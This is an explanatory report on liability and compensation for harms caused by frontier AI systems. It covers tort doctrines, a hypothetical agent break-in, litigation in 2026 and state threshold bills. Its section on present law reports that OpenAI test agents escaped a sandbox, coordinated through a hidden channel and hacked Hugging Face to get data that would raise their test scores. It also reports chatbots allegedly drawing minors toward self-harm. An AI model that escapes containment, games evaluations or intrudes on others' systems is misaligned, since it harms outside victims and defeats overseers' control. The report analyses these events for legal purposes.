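# Liability and compensation terms for harms caused by frontier AI systems, and who should set them

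## How liability and compensation work

Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products that companies build on them. Liability rules determine who pays when one of these systems injures someone, breaks into a computer network or destroys property. They also determine how much that party pays, what the victim must prove and where the money comes from. Much of this law is older than computing and applies to AI companies as it does to everyone else. Legislators have discussed changing it, and AI companies write their own terms into their contracts.

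A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, though each law defines the term differently. A deployer is a business that runs a developer's model in its own product or operations. A third party is someone who is harmed and has no contract with either the developer or the deployer. Third parties mostly have to rely on tort law, which lets one person sue another for a wrong without a prior agreement between them. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case.

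### Paying victims and deterring carelessness

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the U.S. Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: compensating people for injuries, deterring conduct that may cause more of them, and punishing wrongdoers. Courts reserve punishment for exceptional cases. In an ordinary case, the main purposes are compensation and deterrence, and a single payment serves both. If a driver carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a fence and has to pay the owner that amount, the owner can repair the fence and the driver has a reason to drive more carefully.

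The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., author of *The Common Law* (1881), thought that compensating victims could not justify the expense of lawsuits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, he objected that lawsuits use up a great deal of time and money in argument, and that they compensate only people whose injurer was in the wrong and could afford to pay. Someone who breaks a leg on an icy path needs the same treatment as someone hit by a careless driver, but perhaps only the second has anyone to sue. Holmes preferred that people insure themselves against injury, and that liability serve to hold people responsible for damage and deter them from creating dangers. New Zealand has gone a long way in this direction by replacing negligence suits over personal injury with a general public insurance scheme. Victims under such a scheme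 do not need to find a wrongdoer, but other measures have to encourage whatever caution the threat of a suit used to produce.

The law can also deter harm without compensating victims. A regulator's fine costs a careless company as much as a damages award of the same size, but the victim receives none of it. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to the award for the victim's actual loss. The victim receives this money too, but in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), Justice John Paul Stevens repeated the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier view that punitive damages exist to punish the wrongdoer and deter others, not to compensate.

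### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's example is a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal collision. Someone who sues for negligence must ordinarily prove four things:

1. that the defendant owed them a duty of care, as motorists do to pedestrians and other drivers;
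2. that the defendant breached that duty, for instance by acting carelessly;
3. that they suffered an injury of a kind that courts recognise;
4. that the breach caused the injury. The injury must be one that would not have happened otherwise, and the link must be direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated harm of that sort.

The claimant has to show only that each of these is more probable than not, a much lower standard than in criminal cases. Breach depends on what a reasonable person would have done, so a defendant who sincerely did their best can still be liable. In the leading case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but increased it, and the fire burned his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best and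 still held him liable. The third requirement is narrower than it looks, because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, without injury or property damage. This can make it harder for victims of a computer break-in to recover their losses, which may be mostly financial.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. American courts made negligence the general basis of liability in the nineteenth century, but *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* lists injuries by wild animals kept as pets among the exceptions. If such an animal mauls a neighbour, the owner cannot avoid liability by showing that the cage was strong, but the neighbour still has to prove the injury and its cause.

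Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product. The definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) covers injuries to third parties as well as to buyers. Suppose a wheel on a new car collapses because the manufacturer used bad material. The injured driver generally needs to show that a commercial seller sold the car, that the defect was there at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. The driver generally does not have to prove carelessness, which is why lawyers commonly describe product liability as strict. One reason courts have given for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), however, describes product liability as a mix of standards, some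 closer to negligence than others, with considerable variation from state to state.

Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the most recent *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law by the private American Law Institute, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The legal economist Shavell (2024) accepts the first condition but rejects the second. He argues that strict liability has general advantages over negligence in controlling risk, and that the second condition exempts dangerous activities such as hunting, construction and natural gas transmission merely because many people engage in them.

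An earlier edition of the *Restatement* had judges weigh six factors, including an activity's value to the community, when deciding whether it should carry strict liability. Justice Molter (2024), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *Cave Quarries Inc. v. Warex, LLC*, declined to use that test for blasting. He thought it was too vague and counted the activity's value in the wrong direction. Blasting is useful to construction and agriculture, but on the court's reasoning its usefulness doesn't justify making the neighbours bear the damage, because the business can pay for it and recover the cost through its prices. People could disagree about AI in the same way, with some arguing that it is too valuable to carry strict liability and others that such a valuable activity should pay for the harm it causes.

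### Where the rules and the money come from

Court-made tort law applies by default. It imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, so it already covers activities that no legislator has considered. But it develops slowly, because judges rule only on the disputes that reach them, a final judgment can take years or decades, and the parties settle most viable claims before a court decides the point of law.

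A statute can change or replace court-made rules before any accident happens. The U.S. Congress did this for civilian nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which established a liability regime and compulsory insurance. A federal statute can also displace state tort law, wholly or in part, which lawyers call preemption. Since tort law is mostly state law, preemption can remove a victim's claim with no replacement unless Congress provides one.

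A contract allocates losses among its parties. Two especially relevant terms are the liability cap, which limits how much a party may have to pay (statutes can also set caps), and the indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. The parties can make these terms very detailed and can choose them without waiting for a court or legislature.

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a premium and agrees to pay for specified losses. Liability insurance pays compensation the policyholder owes to others, while first-party insurance, which Holmes favoured, pays for the policyholder's own losses. A potential victim can therefore buy first-party insurance without knowing who might injure them. Insurers can also encourage precautions by charging more to companies that take fewer, although van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think this effect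 is overstated.

A no-fault fund pays eligible victims without proof that anyone was careless. In the early twentieth century, American states moved most workplace accidents from the courts to workers' compensation, an administrative system that follows the same idea. A fund usually needs a statute because somebody has to compel contributions and decide who is eligible. Lawmakers combine these instruments, as Congress did with the nuclear statute.

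### Why a contract cannot remove a stranger's claim

Under the general law, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never heard of it. The right to sue for a breach belongs to the victim, and other people cannot waive it by signing a contract between themselves.

In the American case *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) held that Buick owed a duty of care to people other than the immediate purchaser of its car, according to Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel made of defective wood crumbled, and MacPherson was thrown from the car.

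In *EEOC v. Waffle House*, a grill operator named Eric Baker had agreed to take any employment dispute to private arbitration. After the restaurant chain dismissed him, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued the chain in court, partly to obtain money for Baker. The U.S. Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the agency had not signed the agreement. Justice Stevens wrote that it "goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty". Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the agency was doing for Baker what Baker had promised not to do for himself. His objection is consistent with the basic rule that people can limit their own claims by signing a contract.

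The Indiana blasting case shows why courts may treat the customer and the bystander differently. Cave Quarries hired Warex, a blasting company, to bring down a rock wall about twenty-five feet from its own asphalt plant. An undetected seam of mud let the explosives slip, and the blast destroyed the plant. Warex would have been strictly liable if the plant had belonged to a neighbour, but the court held that Cave Quarries, as the customer, had to prove negligence. A customer profits from the blasting, chooses the blaster, and can negotiate the price, an indemnity or an insurance requirement in advance, while a neighbour can do none of these things. Molter added that a customer who hires a blaster is strictly liable to the neighbours alongside the blaster, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming the blaster.

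A contract can still leave someone who isn't a party to it worse off in practice. If it shifts the cost of an accident to a company with little money, a victim may have a valid claim against that company but recover very little.

### An invented accident

In this hypothetical example, D, a frontier developer, licenses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in software on its own) to B, a billing company, for $2 million a year. Their contract caps D's liability at one year's fees. The agent breaks into N, a payments network that has no contract with either D or B. N loses $300 million, but B has only $40 million in assets.

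Suppose first that N sues only B and wins in full. N can collect at most $40 million, about 13 cents on the dollar. B is judgment-proof for the other $260 million, meaning that the award exceeds its assets and insurance. If B then recovers the maximum from D under their contract and passes it all to N, the total rises to $42 million. These sums ignore legal costs and assume that nobody has insurance. But N never agreed to the contract's cap, so if it has its own tort claim against D, it can seek the whole $300 million from D, equal to 150 years of B's fees.

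The difference also affects D's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would have prevented the break-in. If D can lose no more than $2 million, liability alone gives it no reason to buy the safeguard, even though doing so would have saved N sixty times the cost. A public fund that paid N in full out of taxes would solve N's problem but give D no more reason to buy the safeguard.

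The example leaves open whether D or B was careless, and how much of the $300 million is stolen money, repair costs or lost revenue, either of which could change the result. It resembles a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted.

Anyone who writes terms for an accident like this one has to decide:

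1. what N can already recover from D and B, since new terms will either add to those rights or take some of them away;
2. which AI systems the terms cover, and which losses, including whether lost revenue counts;
3. whether N should claim against D, against B or against both, and how the two should divide the bill;
4. whether N must prove carelessness, and whether D should escape liability if it has met certain safety conditions;
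5. what evidence could establish those facts in court, and who has to keep it;
6. whether to limit the amount that N can collect, and how to make sure that the money exists;
7. whether a fund should pay N without proof of fault, and who should contribute to it;
8. how far D and B may shift the cost between themselves by contract;
9. which body has the authority to set the terms: a court, a state legislature, Congress, a regulator, an insurer or the companies;
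10. how much of the decision to leave to experts, and how much to the public.

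## What people harmed by AI systems can recover under present law

N, the payments network in the hypothetical accident, would have to start from existing law. Two real disputes are similar enough to N's situation to be useful. In one, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools. In the other, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. Neither has produced a final judgment, so anyone relying on them has to work from statutes, allegations, a preliminary ruling and settlements.

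### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the internet. The models found a route and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Constantin, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents were looking for data that would raise their test scores.

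OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Reuters had reported on 24 July that OpenAI did not notice for a week (cited in Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26*, 2026).

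Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead made two requests of OpenAI, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). He asked it to release the agents' traces, the records of what they did, for researchers to study, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences. The $100 million is therefore a poor measure of what the breach cost Hugging Face. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Delangue said that his company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. If a company as prominent as Hugging Face considers a lawsuit too demanding, smaller victims may also decide not to pursue good claims.

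On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the hack of Hugging Face. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The agents did not hack LASST, so it needs another basis for suing. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST argues that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators, civil society and the public about the incident.

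LASST does not ask for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party, so a win would not compensate anyone for the harm. LASST wants an injunction, a court order backed by penalties for disobedience. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and from unlawful or unfair business practices (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes that this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. However, the word "knowingly" might weaken the ban on unauthorised access, because if agents broke out again and OpenAI again learned of it a week later, OpenAI could argue that it had not knowingly caused the access.

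OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI also points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Because it took these steps after the breach, they are relevant to whether a court needs to restrain OpenAI now, but much less relevant to whether it should pay for what happened in July.

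### Lawsuits by state governments

Public reports show no ruling in LASST's case so far, but other plaintiffs have since sued AI companies. On 12 November, non-profits sued five AI companies in California to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Four days later, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

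California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let agents into other people's systems. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, which OpenAI reported to his office as cases where it had lost control of agents during testing. Nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

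Unlike LASST, the state wants money as well as an injunction, but a hacked company might receive little of it. The civil penalties are $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, and they go to the government. If a court found that each of the two OpenAI companies the state has named committed one violation per incident, 80 incidents would bring $400,000 in penalties. A court that counted every misled user separately could impose far more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to restore money or property that it acquired through unfair competition. A company whose main expense was investigating and repairing a break-in would recover little through restoration, because OpenAI never received that money.

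Florida had already filed a broader suit on 1 June 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The case mainly concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, and a shooting at a university in Tallahassee. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices among the claims. Florida wants damages, surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In September it also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. According to *La Floride demande une injonction pour empêcher OpenAI de poursuivre le développement*, OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most advanced models and that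 safety rules should apply to the whole industry. The Associated Press reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

### Why hacking laws fit an unintended intrusion badly

N would have trouble suing under hacking statutes, which seem the natural basis for a claim, because they generally require intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Dickinson Wright explains, lets someone who loses at least $5,000 sue over intentional access to a computer without authorisation. N's $300 million loss far exceeds that threshold, but N would still have to show intent. State laws such as California's generally require intentional or knowing conduct too.

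Legislators wrote these laws with human intruders in mind. A person who guesses a colleague's password and reads her email intends to get into her account. But an agent may break into a server because that is a quick way to finish its task, and the people who gave it the task may not know. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes attacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that all took place "without the knowledge of their creators". N would have to show that either the agent or the people behind it had the required intent.

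To find intent in the AI agent, a court would have to accept that software can intend or know something in the legal sense, and that its state of mind counts as the company's. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. This helps N because a company cannot easily disown what its instrument did, though it does not establish intent. A builder who accidentally drills through a neighbour's water pipe may well have to pay for the damage, but he did not intend it.

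According to Lotz, LASST alleges both that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness roughly means suspecting that something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST points out that OpenAI switched off the classifiers (automated filters that block high-risk cyber activity) and gave agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. This looks like good evidence that OpenAI took a risk, but weaker evidence that anyone there suspected an actual attack on an outside company and deliberately avoided confirming it.

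The argument should get stronger as incidents accumulate. LASST also lists an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites. These incidents came to light only after July, so they may prove little about what OpenAI knew when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, which would matter more if he can prove it. A developer that now ran a similar test with similar safeguards could hardly claim to be surprised by a similar result.

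N could instead sue for negligence, which does not require intent, and argue that D released an agent without reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known the agent was risky. But most of N's loss may be purely financial, and negligence law may not cover that kind of loss. A hacking claim does cover it, but requires intent. In October 2026, two senators proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable for their agents' hacking.

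### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence in civil cases that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". A legal commentary on Mondaq traces the concern behind the law to arguments like Air Canada's. After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible. American courts would probably have rejected such arguments anyway, so AB 316 may mostly save claimants the trouble of fighting them.

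The law covers everyone from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it. If N sued in California, neither D nor B could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone, even though B may have had little idea how D's model worked. Three other kinds of argument would remain open to them:

- Causation: D could argue that its model did not cause the loss, for instance because the thieves who took the money were using a different tool.
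- Foreseeability: D could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a billing agent to attack a payments network.
- Comparative fault, which divides responsibility according to blame: D could argue that B gave the agent too much access, or that N had left a known security hole open. If a jury put 20 per cent of the blame on N, its award would normally fall from $300 million to $240 million.

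Foreseeability is likely to cause the most difficulty. D cannot argue in its defence that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and much the same evidence could support both arguments. The distinction still matters because an argument about foreseeability raises the question of what D knew or should have known before the accident, including its test results and any earlier incidents. A developer whose agents have escaped before will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The commentary on Mondaq therefore advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight.

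AB 316 takes a defence away from the defendant but does not create strict liability. LASST cites it in its complaint, but it does not clearly solve the intent problem, because a claimant suing under a hacking statute still has to prove intent. OpenAI can accept that it is responsible for its agents' actions and still deny that anyone knowingly broke into Hugging Face.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

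Product liability also avoids the intent problem, because it depends on a defect and not on anyone's state of mind, but it applies only if a product caused the harm. Lawyers have disagreed over whether software is a product, and a chatbot is a particularly hard case because it supplies mostly words.

In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, which owns the app Character.AI, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots on the app. She alleged that the company did not offer help or notify her when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The law firm Dickinson Wright sees this as a sign that courts are starting to treat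 AI systems as products.

The ruling is an early sign. The court allowed the claims to go forward but did not find that the app was defective or that a defect caused the death, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. An appeal might have resolved more, but in early 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits in states including Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York. Settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it also means that no higher court decides in those cases whether a chatbot is a product, so the next claimant has to argue the point again. OpenAI, for instance, denies responsibility in lawsuits over violence and self-harm, arguing that ChatGPT only passes on information already widely available online. A court that accepted this argument might treat the claims as being about information rather than a defective product.

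The families were also fortunate to have Google as a defendant, because it had far more money than Character.AI. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired the startup's founders. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but in October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court process that lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. Mint reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. It hoped to use the bankruptcy to reach a "global resolution" of the claims against it, which include further private lawsuits and investigations by states and foreign regulators. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes lawsuits by Kentucky, which alleged that the chatbots led children into self-harm, and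 Pennsylvania, which sued after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

Disney opened the bidding for Character.ai's assets by offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to its intellectual property. The company announced the results of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney would get the licence and some of the company's own legal claims for $20 million. A bidder called Smirks and Pangs would get the app, the brand and the AI models for a little over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December on whether to approve the sales, which the company expected to complete around the end of the month.

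The cash in the two bids, from Smirks and Pangs, totals $44.7 million. If all of it went to creditors, they would receive about 45 cents on the dollar if their claims totaled $100 million, and about 89 cents if they totaled $50 million. People with injury claims would probably receive less, because secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy ordinarily rank ahead of them, and two more months of operation at the earlier rate of loss would use up $16 million to $18 million. They could recover more if the company has enough insurance. The company's estimate of its liabilities may differ a good deal from what juries would award.

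The sale has also caused a dispute over users' data. A coalition of states objected on 20 November because the platform's chat records include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The states want the court to exclude at least the most sensitive data from the sale. The company has said it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Stronger privacy conditions could protect millions of people, but they could also lower the sale price and leave less money for people with claims.

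### Gaps in present law

Someone drafting new terms for an accident like N's would find at least these gaps:

1. **Intent.** Hacking statutes may not cover a break-in that no human intended or knew about, even if the victim loses as much as it would to a human hacker.
2. **Product status.** The *Garcia* ruling concerned an app for consumers. A court might see the agent that D licenses to B as a service, although the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. N would also have to show what the defect was.
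3. **Purely financial loss.** If most of the $300 million is lost revenue, N could prove that D was careless and still recover only a fraction of it.
4. **Proof.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and then had to ask OpenAI for the traces. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A victim of a less conspicuous attack might never learn whom to sue. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only once the victim has identified the company and found the money to sue it.
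5. **Ability to pay.** B is judgment-proof for most of N's loss. If D were also bankrupt by the time of judgment, N would have to join D's other creditors.

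## Defining the systems and harms covered as capabilities change

A legislature that wants to close some of these gaps has to decide which AI systems and harms its new terms will cover. Few people would want a rule for disasters to apply to simple systems such as spam filters, so most drafters limit their terms to certain AI models, usually defined by the computing power used to train them, and to certain harms, usually defined by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage.

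### Three sets of thresholds

The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for very large harms if they had published safety documents and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. The bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May.

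The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a model bill that any state could adopt to make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, is already law. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but does not give victims a claim for compensation.

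| | SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | ARCH Act (model bill) | SB 53 (California law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the threshold | Decides when a developer can gain immunity | Decides when a developer is strictly liable | Decides which risks to assess and which incidents to report |
| People | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more substantial injuries or illnesses | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
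| Property | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Infrastructure | No separate test | Significant disruption, with no minimum loss | No separate test |
| Counting | No period or single-incident limit | Single event or any twelve months for deaths and injuries; any twelve months for property | Single incident |
| Kind of event | Weapons of mass destruction, or unsupervised conduct that would be a crime if a human did it | Any harm that the model causes | Help with such weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control |
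| Models | More than 10^26 training operations, or more than $100 million in computing costs | A capability test, for developers that have done a training run above a suggested 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
| N's $300 million loss | Too small for immunity, so N keeps its ordinary claims | Too small on money, but perhaps covered as infrastructure | Too small |

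N's loss is less than a third of every money threshold in the table. This helps N under SB 3444, because D gets no immunity, but hurts it under the ARCH Act, where N would have to fall back on ordinary claims such as negligence unless it could use the part on critical infrastructure. That part has no minimum loss and extends to assets whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on a state's economic stability. N would have a good argument if the break-in stopped employers from paying wages for two days, but a weak one if thieves took the money while payments ran normally.

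SB 53's threshold also describes a foreseeable risk that a developer should look for in advance, whereas a liability statute has to describe harm that has already happened. If a drafter copied California's definition unchanged, N and D would be left arguing over whether a $300 million loss showed that there had been a risk of a billion-dollar loss.

The type of loss matters as well as the amount. SB 53 covers "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as tangible or intangible, so stolen money probably counts, but revenue that N never earned may not. The ARCH Act refers only to "damage to property" and does not define property. Suppose the break-in had cost N $1.2 billion, including $500 million in lost revenue. If a court excluded the lost revenue, the remaining $700 million would fall below the threshold.

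Legislators have mostly settled on the same numbers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but a later Assembly analysis shows that it was more than 50 by September 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally used 100 or more but was amended to more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since enacted SB 315, whose definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

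This helps companies that operate in all three states, but it is weak evidence that $1 billion is the right figure for liability. SB 53's legislative findings give no reason for it. The Future of Life Institute's bill justifies special treatment on the grounds that some harms are too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure against. But B has only $40 million in assets, so harms far below $1 billion would already be too large for a deployer of its size.

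### The cliff at the threshold

With a damage threshold, a small difference in damage can produce a large difference in liability. Suppose N can prove that D's agent caused its loss, and has a 40 per cent chance of proving that D was careless. If the loss is $999 million, D would pay about $400 million on average. If the loss is $1,001 million and the ARCH Act applies, D owes all of it whether or not it was careless, so the extra $2 million of damage adds about $600 million to D's expected liability.

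SB 3444 would create a cliff in the opposite direction. If the damage were $999 million, D would again expect to pay about $400 million, but at $1 billion it would pay nothing if it had met the bill's conditions. D's lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue that the damage was greater, and N's lawyers to argue that it was smaller. D would also have less financial reason to contain a break-in whose damage was about to reach $1 billion.

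Drafters can avoid this by choosing a kind of harm instead of an amount. SB 3261, a rival Illinois bill that Anthropic supported, has a 50-person threshold for reporting incidents, but according to Fortune, it would also make developers liable if their model caused the death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress of even one child. A statute could similarly cover every unsupervised cyberattack by an AI agent, whatever the loss. N would then be covered at $300 million. The parties would still argue about whether an event was a cyberattack, but not about whether it cost $999 million or $1,001 million. However, the statute would also cover many small intrusions, which ordinary insurance and courts might handle well enough.

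### Adding up scattered deaths

The billion-dollar examples concern one accident, but a chatbot could contribute to many separate deaths in different places over several months. SB 53 would probably not count these deaths together, because it requires them to arise from a single incident. SB 3444 has no such limit, so someone could try to add up deaths over a model's lifetime. Each death would still have to result from a weapon of mass destruction or from conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

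The ARCH Act covers scattered deaths by adding up those from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve months. Nine deaths a month would total 108, which is over the threshold of 100. The twelve months can span two calendar years, so 60 deaths between July and December and another 45 between January and June would also exceed the threshold, even if neither calendar year reached 100.

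A total of this kind depends on how many people use a product as well as how dangerous it is. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to one death a year for every 4 million users. That makes 125 deaths, enough to make its developer strictly liable. A rival chatbot with 1 million users contributes to 50 deaths and stays below the threshold, although it is 200 times as dangerous per user. This is hard to defend if the aim is to compensate families, whose loss is the same in both cases, but a total makes more sense if the aim is to deal with harm on a scale that only a few companies can cause.

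It also creates a heavy burden of proof. A family that sued over one death might have to show that the same developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths. The evidence would be in other families' medical records and private conversations, and some of those families might already have settled. The family of the first person to die could not know whether the statute covered them until enough others had died.

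Property damage raises a similar question. If D's agent broke into four payments networks in one night and each lost $300 million, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but under a single-incident test the networks would have to argue that the four break-ins were one incident. They would not need to argue this under the ARCH Act, which totals losses over twelve months. However, the Act's provisions on deaths and injuries refer to "one or more AI models" from a single developer, and its property provision does not, so a developer could argue that losses from two of its models should not be added together.

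### Who can bring the claim

The ARCH Act gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but it defines catastrophic harm mainly by totals across many people, such as 100 deaths. On a literal reading, a family that lost one person could not sue. The only private claimants would be those who alone lost more than $1 billion, and perhaps the owners of disrupted infrastructure.

A court would probably reject this reading, because the bill lets people sue "individually or as a member of a class" and one of its stated purposes is to give victims a remedy. But a developer facing a billion-dollar claim would have a strong incentive to argue for it. The bill also leaves open whether, if a power failure kills 100 people, someone with a broken arm or a shop that lost a day's sales could sue under the strict liability rule. The claim must also arise from a "violation" of the section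 on strict liability, although that section only makes developers pay and does not prohibit anything.

The fault comes from using one definition for two purposes. The total should decide whether the special rule applies, and a separate provision should decide what each person can recover. A better version might read: "If a catastrophic harm occurs, any person who suffers death, bodily injury or property damage as part of it may recover for that person's own loss." The drafter would still have to decide whether lost revenue counts, but each claimant would know they could sue.

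### Why definitions age

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a convenient boundary because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. All three texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations. But the harm depends on what the model can do, which compute does not directly measure.

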